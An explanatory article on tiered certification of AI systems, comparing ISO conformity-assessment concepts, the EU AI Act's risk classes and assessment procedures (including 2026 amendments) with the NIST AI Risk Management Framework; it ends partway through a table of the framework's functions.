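# Tiered certification of AI systems under the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

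## What certification is and what its levels can mean

Certification is a written statement by an independent party that something meets stated requirements. Medical device manufacturers, food producers and welders hold such certificates, and legislators and standards bodies are now extending the practice to artificial intelligence. A tiered scheme issues certificates at more than one level. Depending on the scheme, the levels may rank how dangerous a use is, how rigorous the checks were, or how well the product performed.

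Most discussions of certifying AI focus on a law, a guidance document and a standard. The law is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, which is binding and imposes duties that take effect in stages. Its detailed requirements fall mainly on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, also have duties.

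The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is guidance that the OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, lists as non-binding and voluntary. NIST has been working on a revision, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

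ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and can hire an outside body to certify their management system.

### From a requirement to a certificate

The common vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, detailed or general, and may come from a law, a standard or a technical specification. The assessment can cover a product, process, service, set of data, person or organisation, or several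 of these together.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and one requirement is that the software must shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. The assessor first chooses which version of the software to examine and which applications, from which trades, to test it with. This step is called selection. The next step, determination, is to gather evidence by running the applications through the software and counting how many men and women it shortlists. A reviewer then considers whether the selection and the evidence are good enough (perhaps every application came from one country), and somebody uses that review to decide whether the company has demonstrated that it meets the requirement. If it has, the assessor issues a statement saying so, which ISO calls an attestation. To keep the statement valid over time, the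 assessor repeats parts of the work, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement.

Any of these steps can go wrong on its own, and in AI the problem often starts with the requirement. Kuch and Kirmes point out in *AI Certification*, a paper from Germany's national accreditation body, that assessors still lack objective measures of bias in a dataset and an agreed threshold above which a model counts as robust. The two percentage points in the example were made up. Another certifier could justify five equally well, and two honest assessors would then reach opposite results on the same software.

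Evidence can come from testing, inspection or audits. Testing uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object. An inspector examines the object and decides whether it meets the requirements, relying on professional judgement where those requirements are general. An auditor collects information about the object, very often a management system, and evaluates how far it meets the requirements.

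"Validation" means something different in machine learning than in ISO standards. Machine learning engineers validate a model by scoring it on data held back from training, usually while they are still adjusting it. In ISO's vocabulary, validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. Kuch and Kirmes add that a developer's own test methods are usually unsuitable for conformity assessment, because assessors need methods that give comparable and reproducible results across many systems.

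### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object checks it. ISO still counts an internal audit as first-party if an outside consultant carries it out on the organisation's behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the object checks it. ISO's examples include purchasers, consumer groups, and regulators that enforce product law in the public interest. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

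A first-party attestation is called a declaration and a third-party attestation is called a certification, but there is no word for a second-party attestation. So a company that tests its own software and signs a statement has made a declaration, even if it advertises the software as "certified". The distinction matters under the AI Act, which lets many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves but requires others to use a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated.

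Independence also differs from impartiality. ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can be independent but not fully impartial, because the companies it certifies pay it. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, lists this payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

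Accreditation is the check on the checker. An accreditation body attests that a certifier, inspector or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited body may certify, and they attribute the rule to ISO/IEC 17000. The definition in that standard contains no such condition, and ISO tells buyers on its website that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. A buyer who cares about the difference therefore has to look for it. (ISO itself certifies no one.)

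Accreditation always covers a stated kind of work, and a separate standard sets the terms for each kind:

- ISO/IEC 17065, published as ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), is for bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1, the 2015 rulebook with the passage on payment, is for bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. The current edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), sorts them into two types by independence, where the previous edition had three.
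- ISO/IEC 17025, or ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), is for laboratories.

A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 has shown that it can measure an error rate properly, but not that it can judge the quality of a company's procedures for handling complaints. An auditor of management systems has not shown that it can measure an error rate.

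CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from two European standards organisations, places these standards in the middle of five layers. Layer 5 contains the requirements on the object being assessed, and layer 4 contains any extra rules for assessing a particular field, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for those who audit AI management systems. Layer 3 contains the general standards for assessors, and layer 2 covers the activities for which an assessor seeks accreditation. Layer 1 is ISO/IEC 17011, which governs the accreditation bodies. When specialists refer to "level 3 standards", the number identifies the layer and does not indicate quality or safety.

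### What can carry a certificate in AI

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with the software, data feeds and hardware that put it to use. Kuch and Kirmes match these parts, and the organisation behind them, to suitable kinds of assessment. The table follows their scheme and adds rows for the development process, which falls within the scope of ISO/IEC 17065, and for persons, whose certification is covered by ISO/IEC 17024. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 came out in April 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* (2026).

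| Object | Kind of assessment | Standard for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Audit of its management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Development process | Process certification | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Dataset | Inspection, testing | ISO/IEC 17020, 17025 |
| Model | Inspection, validation, testing | ISO/IEC 17020, 17029, 17025 |
| Complete AI system | Product certification with surveillance | ISO/IEC 17065 |
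| Person | Certification of persons | ISO/IEC 17024 |

An inspection or test of a dataset or model can stand alone, or it can supply evidence for a product certificate.

Suppose the company with the recruitment software holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO, certifying a management system demonstrates that the system conforms to the standard, that the company has put it into effect, and that it can consistently achieve the company's stated policy and objectives. An auditor could grant the certificate after finding that fairness reviews were held on schedule, staff were trained and complaints were properly logged. The software could still be shortlisting men at twice the rate of equally qualified women, with the gap undetected because the reviews covered too few applications. Even a careful auditor could miss this, because every such audit relies on samples and, according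 to the 2015 rulebook, does not guarantee complete conformity.

Conversely, if a laboratory tests the model and finds no gap between men and women, a buyer still does not know whether the company would notice a gap introduced by next month's update. The test also does not cover an employer who uses the same model on applications in another language with a different cut-off score, because that employer is running a different system. A certificate in AI auditing held by one of the company's engineers is evidence about the engineer. Because a management-system certificate does not certify a product, companies are supposed to keep its mark off their products and packaging. A reader should look for the certificate's scope, which for a product names the product, the scheme and the standards applied, with their dates.

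Kuch and Kirmes give the organisation's certificate more weight than this. For complex "black-box" models, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, they call certification of the management system "the only trust anchor available". They reason that a management system lets an organisation control where it uses a model and, to some degree, the model's inputs and outputs. That seems right, but it makes the certificate indirect evidence about the product, valuable mainly while direct evidence is missing. Kuch and Kirmes also expect certifiers to inspect and test the AI systems themselves.

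### Three meanings of "tier"

Risk tiers rank uses by how much harm they could do and determine which requirements apply. EU law sorts medical devices into classes this way. CEN-CENELEC notes that most devices containing software fall into class IIa or higher, where the manufacturer needs a notified body.

An assurance level ranks a check by its depth and independence, so readers can judge how far to rely on the result. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven levels of increasing rigour.

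A performance grade ranks the measured result. The EU energy label, for example, grades refrigerators and washing machines from A to G.

These scales can vary independently. A refrigerator's A rating is based on the manufacturer's own measurements, so a product can get the top performance grade with little checking. Even among product certificates, the depth of checking varies widely. Some schemes, as ISO describes them, combine initial testing with an assessment of the supplier's quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting what it provides) and later take samples from the factory and the open market. Others issue a certificate based only on a test of one specimen of the type.

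Legislators often deliberately tie the depth of assessment to the level of risk. EU rules on personal protective equipment have three risk categories, and CEN-CENELEC describes the assessment each requires. In category I, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In category II, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and the manufacturer oversees production. Category III requires the same examination and adds outside supervision of production, in which the notified body either tests samples at random intervals or assesses the factory's quality system. The AI Act ties assessment to risk more loosely, since a system can be classed as high-risk and still undergo no outside assessment.

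A "Level 3" label on the recruitment software could mean that the software's errors might deprive people of their livelihoods, that an outside laboratory spent a month examining it, or that it scored in the top band for accuracy. Someone who mistakes a risk tier for a performance grade will read a warning as a recommendation.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

According to ISO, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee. EU product law, however, gives legal effect to following certain standards. The legislator writes the essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out the technical detail. A standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in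 the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The Commission made its request for the AI Act in 2023.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the harmonised standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on data quality gets no presumption on human oversight. Authorities can also rebut the presumption by showing that a product does not comply with the law. The presumption comes from following the standard and does not require a certificate, so a provider that assesses itself can still benefit from it. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption from it unless the Commission cites a European version of that standard in the Official Journal.

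Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may meet the law's requirements in another way, but it must then prove compliance without the presumption of conformity, and in some sectors it also faces a more thorough check. For radio equipment, CEN-CENELEC reports that a manufacturer who uses the harmonised standards may assess its own product, while one who doesn't must have a notified body either examine the design or assess its full quality system.

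## The case for legal risk classes: the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts risk tiers into law. The legislator lists the uses it considers dangerous, sorts them into classes and sets duties for each class before anyone sells a product.

Legal risk classes let a company find out what the law will require before it spends money building an AI system. If recruitment is on a published list of high-risk uses, a company considering software that ranks job applications can look up its duties and budget for them, and its competitors have to do the same. A company that makes spam filters can check the same list, see that they are not on it, and proceed without those duties. Job applicants benefit too, because their protection no longer depends on whether an employer thought to ask for it. Risk classes also let lawmakers reserve assessment, which costs money, for the uses where errors do the most damage.

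In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and rewrote parts of the rules on classification and assessment. Much earlier commentary is therefore out of date. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows what the legislator added and deleted.

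### The classes

Article 5 outright bans selling or using AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, predicts crimes from personality profiles alone, or builds face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator breaks these two bans only if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

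The Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give deployers usable instructions, and make human oversight possible. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment.

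These duties contain very few numbers. A system's class determines what its provider must address, but most of the specifics are left to standards or to the provider. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but they choose the metrics and thresholds themselves. The maker of the recruitment software, for example, sets its own limit on the gap between men and women.

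Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

The Act requires no conformity assessment for other AI systems, though Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Organisations that provide or use any AI system must still take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.

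### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) deals with products. Annex I lists EU product laws, and its Section A now contains eleven, on toys, lifts, boats, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product.

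Section B of the annex lists further laws, including those on cars, trains and aircraft. AI in products covered by these laws can also be high-risk, but almost none of the Act's duties apply to it. The EU intends to write equivalent requirements into these laws instead.

A system's risk class can depend on whether it counts as a safety component. The European Union conceded in 2026 that the original definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked covering too many systems. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

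An AI controller in a gas boiler has a safety function if its job is to detect carbon monoxide and shut off the burner. If it only learns when the household is out in order to save fuel, it has no safety function, and the new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience and the like. But if a fault in the fuel-saving controller could leave the burner running with too little air, Article 6(1b) brings the controller back in because its failure would endanger health, whatever purpose the provider wrote in the manual. The narrowing therefore mainly helps makers of software that can only fail harmlessly.

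Another new paragraph, Article 6(1c), removes products from the high-risk class if they need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

The other route, Article 6(2), ignores product law and looks at the use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics, meaning remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition
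2. safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
3. education, including admissions, grading and exam monitoring
4. employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal
5. essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. courts and elections

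The Commission can add uses within these areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Adding a use in an entirely new area requires new legislation. This keeps the list predictable but would slow the response to a serious risk in an area nobody anticipated.

A provider can also argue that its system is exempt from the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

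A provider can claim the exemption without prior approval. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. Until 2026 the registration also had to include a short summary of the grounds for the claim. The European Union removed that requirement, so the provider now registers which condition it relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies. An outsider who suspects a false claim therefore has less information to check it, although authorities can still demand the full reasoning.

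### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns the procedures. A provider should first ask whether one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I covers its system. If so, it follows the procedure in that law, even when the system also appears in Annex III. (The rule for such overlaps is new.)

If no such law applies and the system falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider uses internal control, set out in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements, and it confirms that the development process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Then it signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking to indicate that the system meets EU rules, and registers the system. In ISO's vocabulary,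 this process produces a declaration rather than a certificate.

The provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing). If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use the Annex VII procedure.

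Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation for each AI system. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can also demand more evidence or tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable means has failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I products. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically and may retest the AI system during those audits.

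| System | Procedure | Is a notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, standards or common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, all other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Procedure in the product law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually, though some product laws let a manufacturer who follows standards assess itself |
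| Products under Annex I, Section B | Whatever the product law provides | Depends on the product law |

### Three systems under the rules

The recruitment software falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers tools that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Its provider almost certainly can't claim an exemption by calling the ranking "preparatory" because a human makes the final choice. Ranking applicants by likely performance is profiling, which rules out the exemption. A simpler tool that only converts CVs into a common format has a much better claim. The ranking software goes through internal control, so no outside body has to examine it, regardless of how many applicants it rejects.

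Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on a concert hall's cameras with photographs of people the hall has banned. Article 5 does not forbid this, because its ban on live face identification in public places covers only law enforcement (with exceptions for finding certain victims, stopping grave threats and locating suspects in serious crimes). Data protection law might forbid it, and Annex III covers biometric systems only where other law permits them. If the use is lawful, the software falls under point 1 of Annex III as a remote identification system. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face does not, because it only confirms that one person is who they claim to be.

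The company then needs a notified body if the set of standards is incomplete. Once the standards exist and the company applies all of them, it may assess itself. So the only Annex III systems that ever need an outside assessor need one only while there is a gap in the standards. If the customer were a police force, a public market surveillance authority would take the notified body's place in the Annex VII procedure.

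Software that flags suspected tumours on chest scans takes the product route. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers it and, as with most devices containing software, requires a notified body to assess it, so the software meets both conditions of Article 6(1). The manufacturer follows the medical device procedure, which incorporates the AI Act's requirements and ends with a single declaration of conformity under both laws. If the same software also sorted emergency patients by urgency, which is an Annex III use, the manufacturer would still follow only the medical device procedure.

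Notified bodies for medical devices can do this work under their existing designation if the authorities have already checked them against some of the AI Act's criteria, including independence and relevant expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. A company that had trusted the original timetable had by then done most of its preparation, which weakens the argument that the law gives firms certainty about their obligations.

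A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Employers who want an assessed product should ask when the first unit was sold.

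### What the accreditation experts found

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of every assessment procedure and every product category, showing which procedures a manufacturer may use for each category. All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, and two of them, Kuch and Kirmes, also wrote the paper on AI certification discussed above.

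Most of the product laws choose from a common EU set of eight procedures, called modules A to H. In module A the manufacturer checks everything itself. In module B a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and in module H the body assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. The journal accepted the article in March 2026, when the amendment was still a proposal, so each finding needs checking against the final text.

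Their most basic complaint is that the risk class of AI in products depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. Suppose a manufacturer has always been allowed to assess a simple product itself, and then replaces a mechanical safety switch with a trained model. The product law still requires no third-party assessment, so the AI is not high-risk, even if the model has made the product more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues point out that, according to the Act's preamble, AI may bring risks that product laws do not address. Under the amendment, Article 6(1) still depends on what the product law requires, and the new exclusion for radio interference makes the high-risk class slightly smaller.

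Jacobs and colleagues also found an ambiguity about standards. Some product laws, such as those on toys and certain boats, require a notified body only if the manufacturer has not applied harmonised standards. Read literally, Article 6(1) suggests that such products don't "require" a third-party assessment, so AI in them would escape the high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues argued for a wider reading that would include it. Article 43(3) lets makers of high-risk products keep their self-assessment option if they also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements, and that rule would be pointless if such products were never high-risk. The final text supports the wider reading by implication. It confirms that putting a high-risk AI system in a product does not take away the manufacturer's choice of procedure, which makes sense only if products with such a choice can be high-risk. An AI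 safety component in a toy can therefore be high-risk and still go to market without outside assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues consider the gap for custom-made medical devices the most urgent. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts these devices from third-party assessment, even in its higher risk classes, unless they are class III implants. AI in exempt devices is therefore not high-risk by the product route, so the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight and documentation don't apply through that route either. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a treatment decision where an error could kill the patient. They believe the legislator overlooked the problem, and the 2026 amendment does not fix it. The gap is probably narrow for now, because a custom-made device must be made to a prescription for a particular patient, which excludes mass-produced programs.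 It could widen if doctors start ordering models fitted to individual patients.

A further finding, now out of date, is that several of the modules cover the product but not the organisation behind it. Under modules B and C together, for example, a notified body examines the design or a specimen, and the manufacturer then oversees production itself. That may be enough for a pressure valve, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for a model that keeps learning or that nobody can fully predict, because a one-off examination cannot show how the company will react when the model's behaviour changes. The original Article 43(3) added checks of the technical documentation to these procedures, but not of the quality management system.

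The Commission proposed to add the missing assessment of the quality management system, but its proposal also deleted the sentence that required the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues feared that this would create the opposite problem. Under module H, a notified body could have approved the organisation without examining the AI.

The legislator avoided that in the final Article 43(3), which requires assessment and later surveillance of the quality management system and keeps the notified body's powers to inspect data, demand tests and, as a last resort, examine the model. On paper, the diagnostic software now gets both kinds of check.

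Article 43(3) incorporates provisions from Annex VII that describe work by a notified body, but it also lets some manufacturers proceed without one. It does not specify who then assesses and audits the quality management system. The manufacturer probably does, which would make the new safeguard much weaker for toys than for medical devices.

The amendment also left internal control unchanged. Jacobs and colleagues object that Annex VI requires only a single check of the quality management system and no audits like those under Annex VII. That criticism still applies to the recruitment software and to nearly everything else in Annex III.

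They were satisfied with the rules for assessors. The European accreditation bodies recommend ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for Annex VII and for most of the relevant modules. Where they recommend the standard for auditors of management systems instead, they also require product knowledge.

### Machinery goes its own way

Jacobs and colleagues' account of machinery no longer describes the law. They treated machinery as a partial success because the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, and that requirement automatically made such systems high-risk under the AI Act.

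The European Union has since moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the manufacturer's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements there that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

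The move spares manufacturers from working with two laws at once, but it also means that the improved Article 43(3) will not apply to machinery. The Machinery Regulation offers modules B and C as one option even for its most sensitive category, so a robot maker might still avoid a separate audit of its quality management system, depending on how the Commission words the new requirements.

### The AI Office as assessor

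The amendment gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, a role in some third-party assessments. The Office is now solely responsible for supervising two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model. Exceptions to this group include products under Annex I and systems that police or border authorities provide. The second group is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

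If a system in either group is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing it before it goes on sale. The Commission must delegate the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment immediately if it performs poorly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

Few systems will meet these conditions, because most Annex III uses never need third-party assessment and the exceptions remove most of the products that do. One plausible case is a large AI developer that builds an emotion-recognition system on its own model before the standards are ready. In the ordinary procedure, the provider may choose any notified body. Under these conditions, it applies to the Commission, which appears to choose the body. The assessor then has one less reason to be lenient, because the provider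 can't shop around, but the provider still pays for the assessment.

### General-purpose models

Classifying AI by its use works badly for a model that can draft a contract, grade an essay and write software. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems.

Every provider of such a model must prepare technical documentation, including the computing power and energy used in training, and must give companies that build on the model the information they need. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

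Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

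The threshold is an unusual risk tier because it measures the computing power used to train a model, whereas Annex III classifies systems by their use. Its advantage is that a company can calculate the figure before training ends. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods will let smaller runs produce more capable models. EU legislators foresaw this and required the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops.

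None of these duties leads to a conformity assessment. The Act defines that term for high-risk systems only, so a general-purpose model gets no certificate from a notified body and no CE marking, however capable it is. Providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They can show compliance by following a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Such a code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, since the European Union confirmed in 2026 that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity.

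The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The two sets of rules both apply when a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model. If the recruitment software runs on a model bought from another developer, the software company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to assess all of it. It will know little about the model's training data unless the developer tells it. The Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access the software company needs, and the amendment made breaches of that duty punishable by fines.

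### Too heavy, or too lenient?

Critics disagree about whether the Act regulates too much or too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, an article for a constitutional law blog, Raposo (2026) says that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they have only given the EU more time.

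The legislator partly agrees, conceding in the amendment's preamble that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, but attributes this more to late standards and slow national authorities than to the requirements themselves. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies run a simpler quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before. Small and medium-sized companies could already use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the amendment extends that option to slightly larger companies. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify cases where a product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act.

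Raposo is still largely right about the substance. The requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy are nearly the same as before, so a company that found them excessive in 2025 will still find them excessive in 2027. Machinery makers are the main exception, and even they will face similar requirements under another law. The better defence of the Act is that these duties come with little outside control. Most Annex III providers can sell without anyone's permission, and a careful company would do much of the required work anyway, such as testing the product, knowing the data and writing down how the product works. The burden is heaviest for small firms that do these things informally and now have to prove it.

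That defence supports the other side's argument. Under Annex III, a bank's credit-scoring system, a university's admissions software and an AI lie detector for the police all go through internal control. The companies that profit from these systems decide whether the systems comply, and sometimes whether the rules apply to them at all. A high-risk classification shows that lawmakers consider a use dangerous, but gives very little indication of whether anyone independent has examined the product.

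Defenders of self-assessment reply that a provider that signs the declaration takes legal responsibility for its truth, and that authorities can demand the documentation, investigate and order a system off the market. Defenders can also argue that requiring an outside assessment for every Annex III system would create a backlog that notified bodies could not clear. Both points are fair, but the first depends on somebody suspecting a problem. Rejected applicants seldom know that a ranking was biased, and authorities will not check every file.

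The Commission can make the Act stricter without new legislation. Article 43(6) lets it extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III areas, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence about internal control cannot start to accumulate until providers begin using it in earnest, around December 2027, so a change based on experience is unlikely before the end of the decade.

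## The case for voluntary risk management: the NIST framework

Under the AI Act, a company whose software ranks job applicants has the same duties whether its customers read every application or automatically reject the bottom half. NIST would have the company work out how dangerous each use is, decide how much risk to accept, and concentrate its effort where the danger is greatest.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. Congress ordered it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it after a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. Organisations in any industry can use all of it or only the parts they want.

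### Why NIST leaves the limits to others

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining them. Suppose a program that summarises documents invents a fact in one summary out of 200. If an office uses it for meeting notes, someone who attended will probably notice the error. If a hospital uses it on patient records, a doctor may prescribe the wrong treatment. NIST describes this danger in its Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 supplement to the framework. The hospital runs a much greater risk than the office at the same error rate.

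NIST's argument is strongest when two employers use the same ranking software with different amounts of human review. A legal list of dangerous uses can't easily distinguish between them, even though it can distinguish a hospital from an office.

NIST also does not prescribe a "risk tolerance", its term for an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST says organisations should follow any limits that laws or industry rules already set, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It leaves this to them because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and changes as systems and norms change, and because organisations have different priorities and resources.

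The organisation that sets the risk tolerance is often not the one harmed. A software company loses little when its product wrongly rejects an applicant. NIST recommends consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates a high risk of harming applicants can also decide that it needn't consult them.

A fixed checklist can fail in practice because the data an AI system handles can change after release, so a risk that was small in the laboratory may grow in use. Companies can also game a measure once they know what it is. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating in AI security.

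The framework's flexibility has already helped NIST keep up with generative AI. When NIST published the framework in January 2023, it noted that existing guidance could not deal with the technology's risks. Eighteen months later, it issued the Generative AI Profile without having to revise the framework. The EU, by contrast, needs new legislation to add a new area to its list of high-risk uses.

Still, guidance goes out of date even when it isn't a checklist. The 2024 profile cites research finding that language models gave people planning biological attacks minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. A company that relied on that passage today would be using evidence about models several generations old.

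### What the framework contains

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In plain terms, a system should:

- work accurately and dependably for its intended use
- not endanger people, property or the environment
- withstand attacks and recover from failures
- be open to scrutiny, with somebody answerable for it
- be understandable, both in how it works and in what its outputs mean
- protect people's privacy
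- treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't do its job is not worth trusting however well it protects privacy. The characteristics can conflict. For example, removing personal details from scarce data protects privacy but may make the system less accurate. NIST leaves organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and explain their choices. It also says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is a good reason not to average them into one score.

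The framework's core has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence or two describing something the organisation should have done or put in place.

| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training | 19 | Keep an inventory of AI systems (1.6) |
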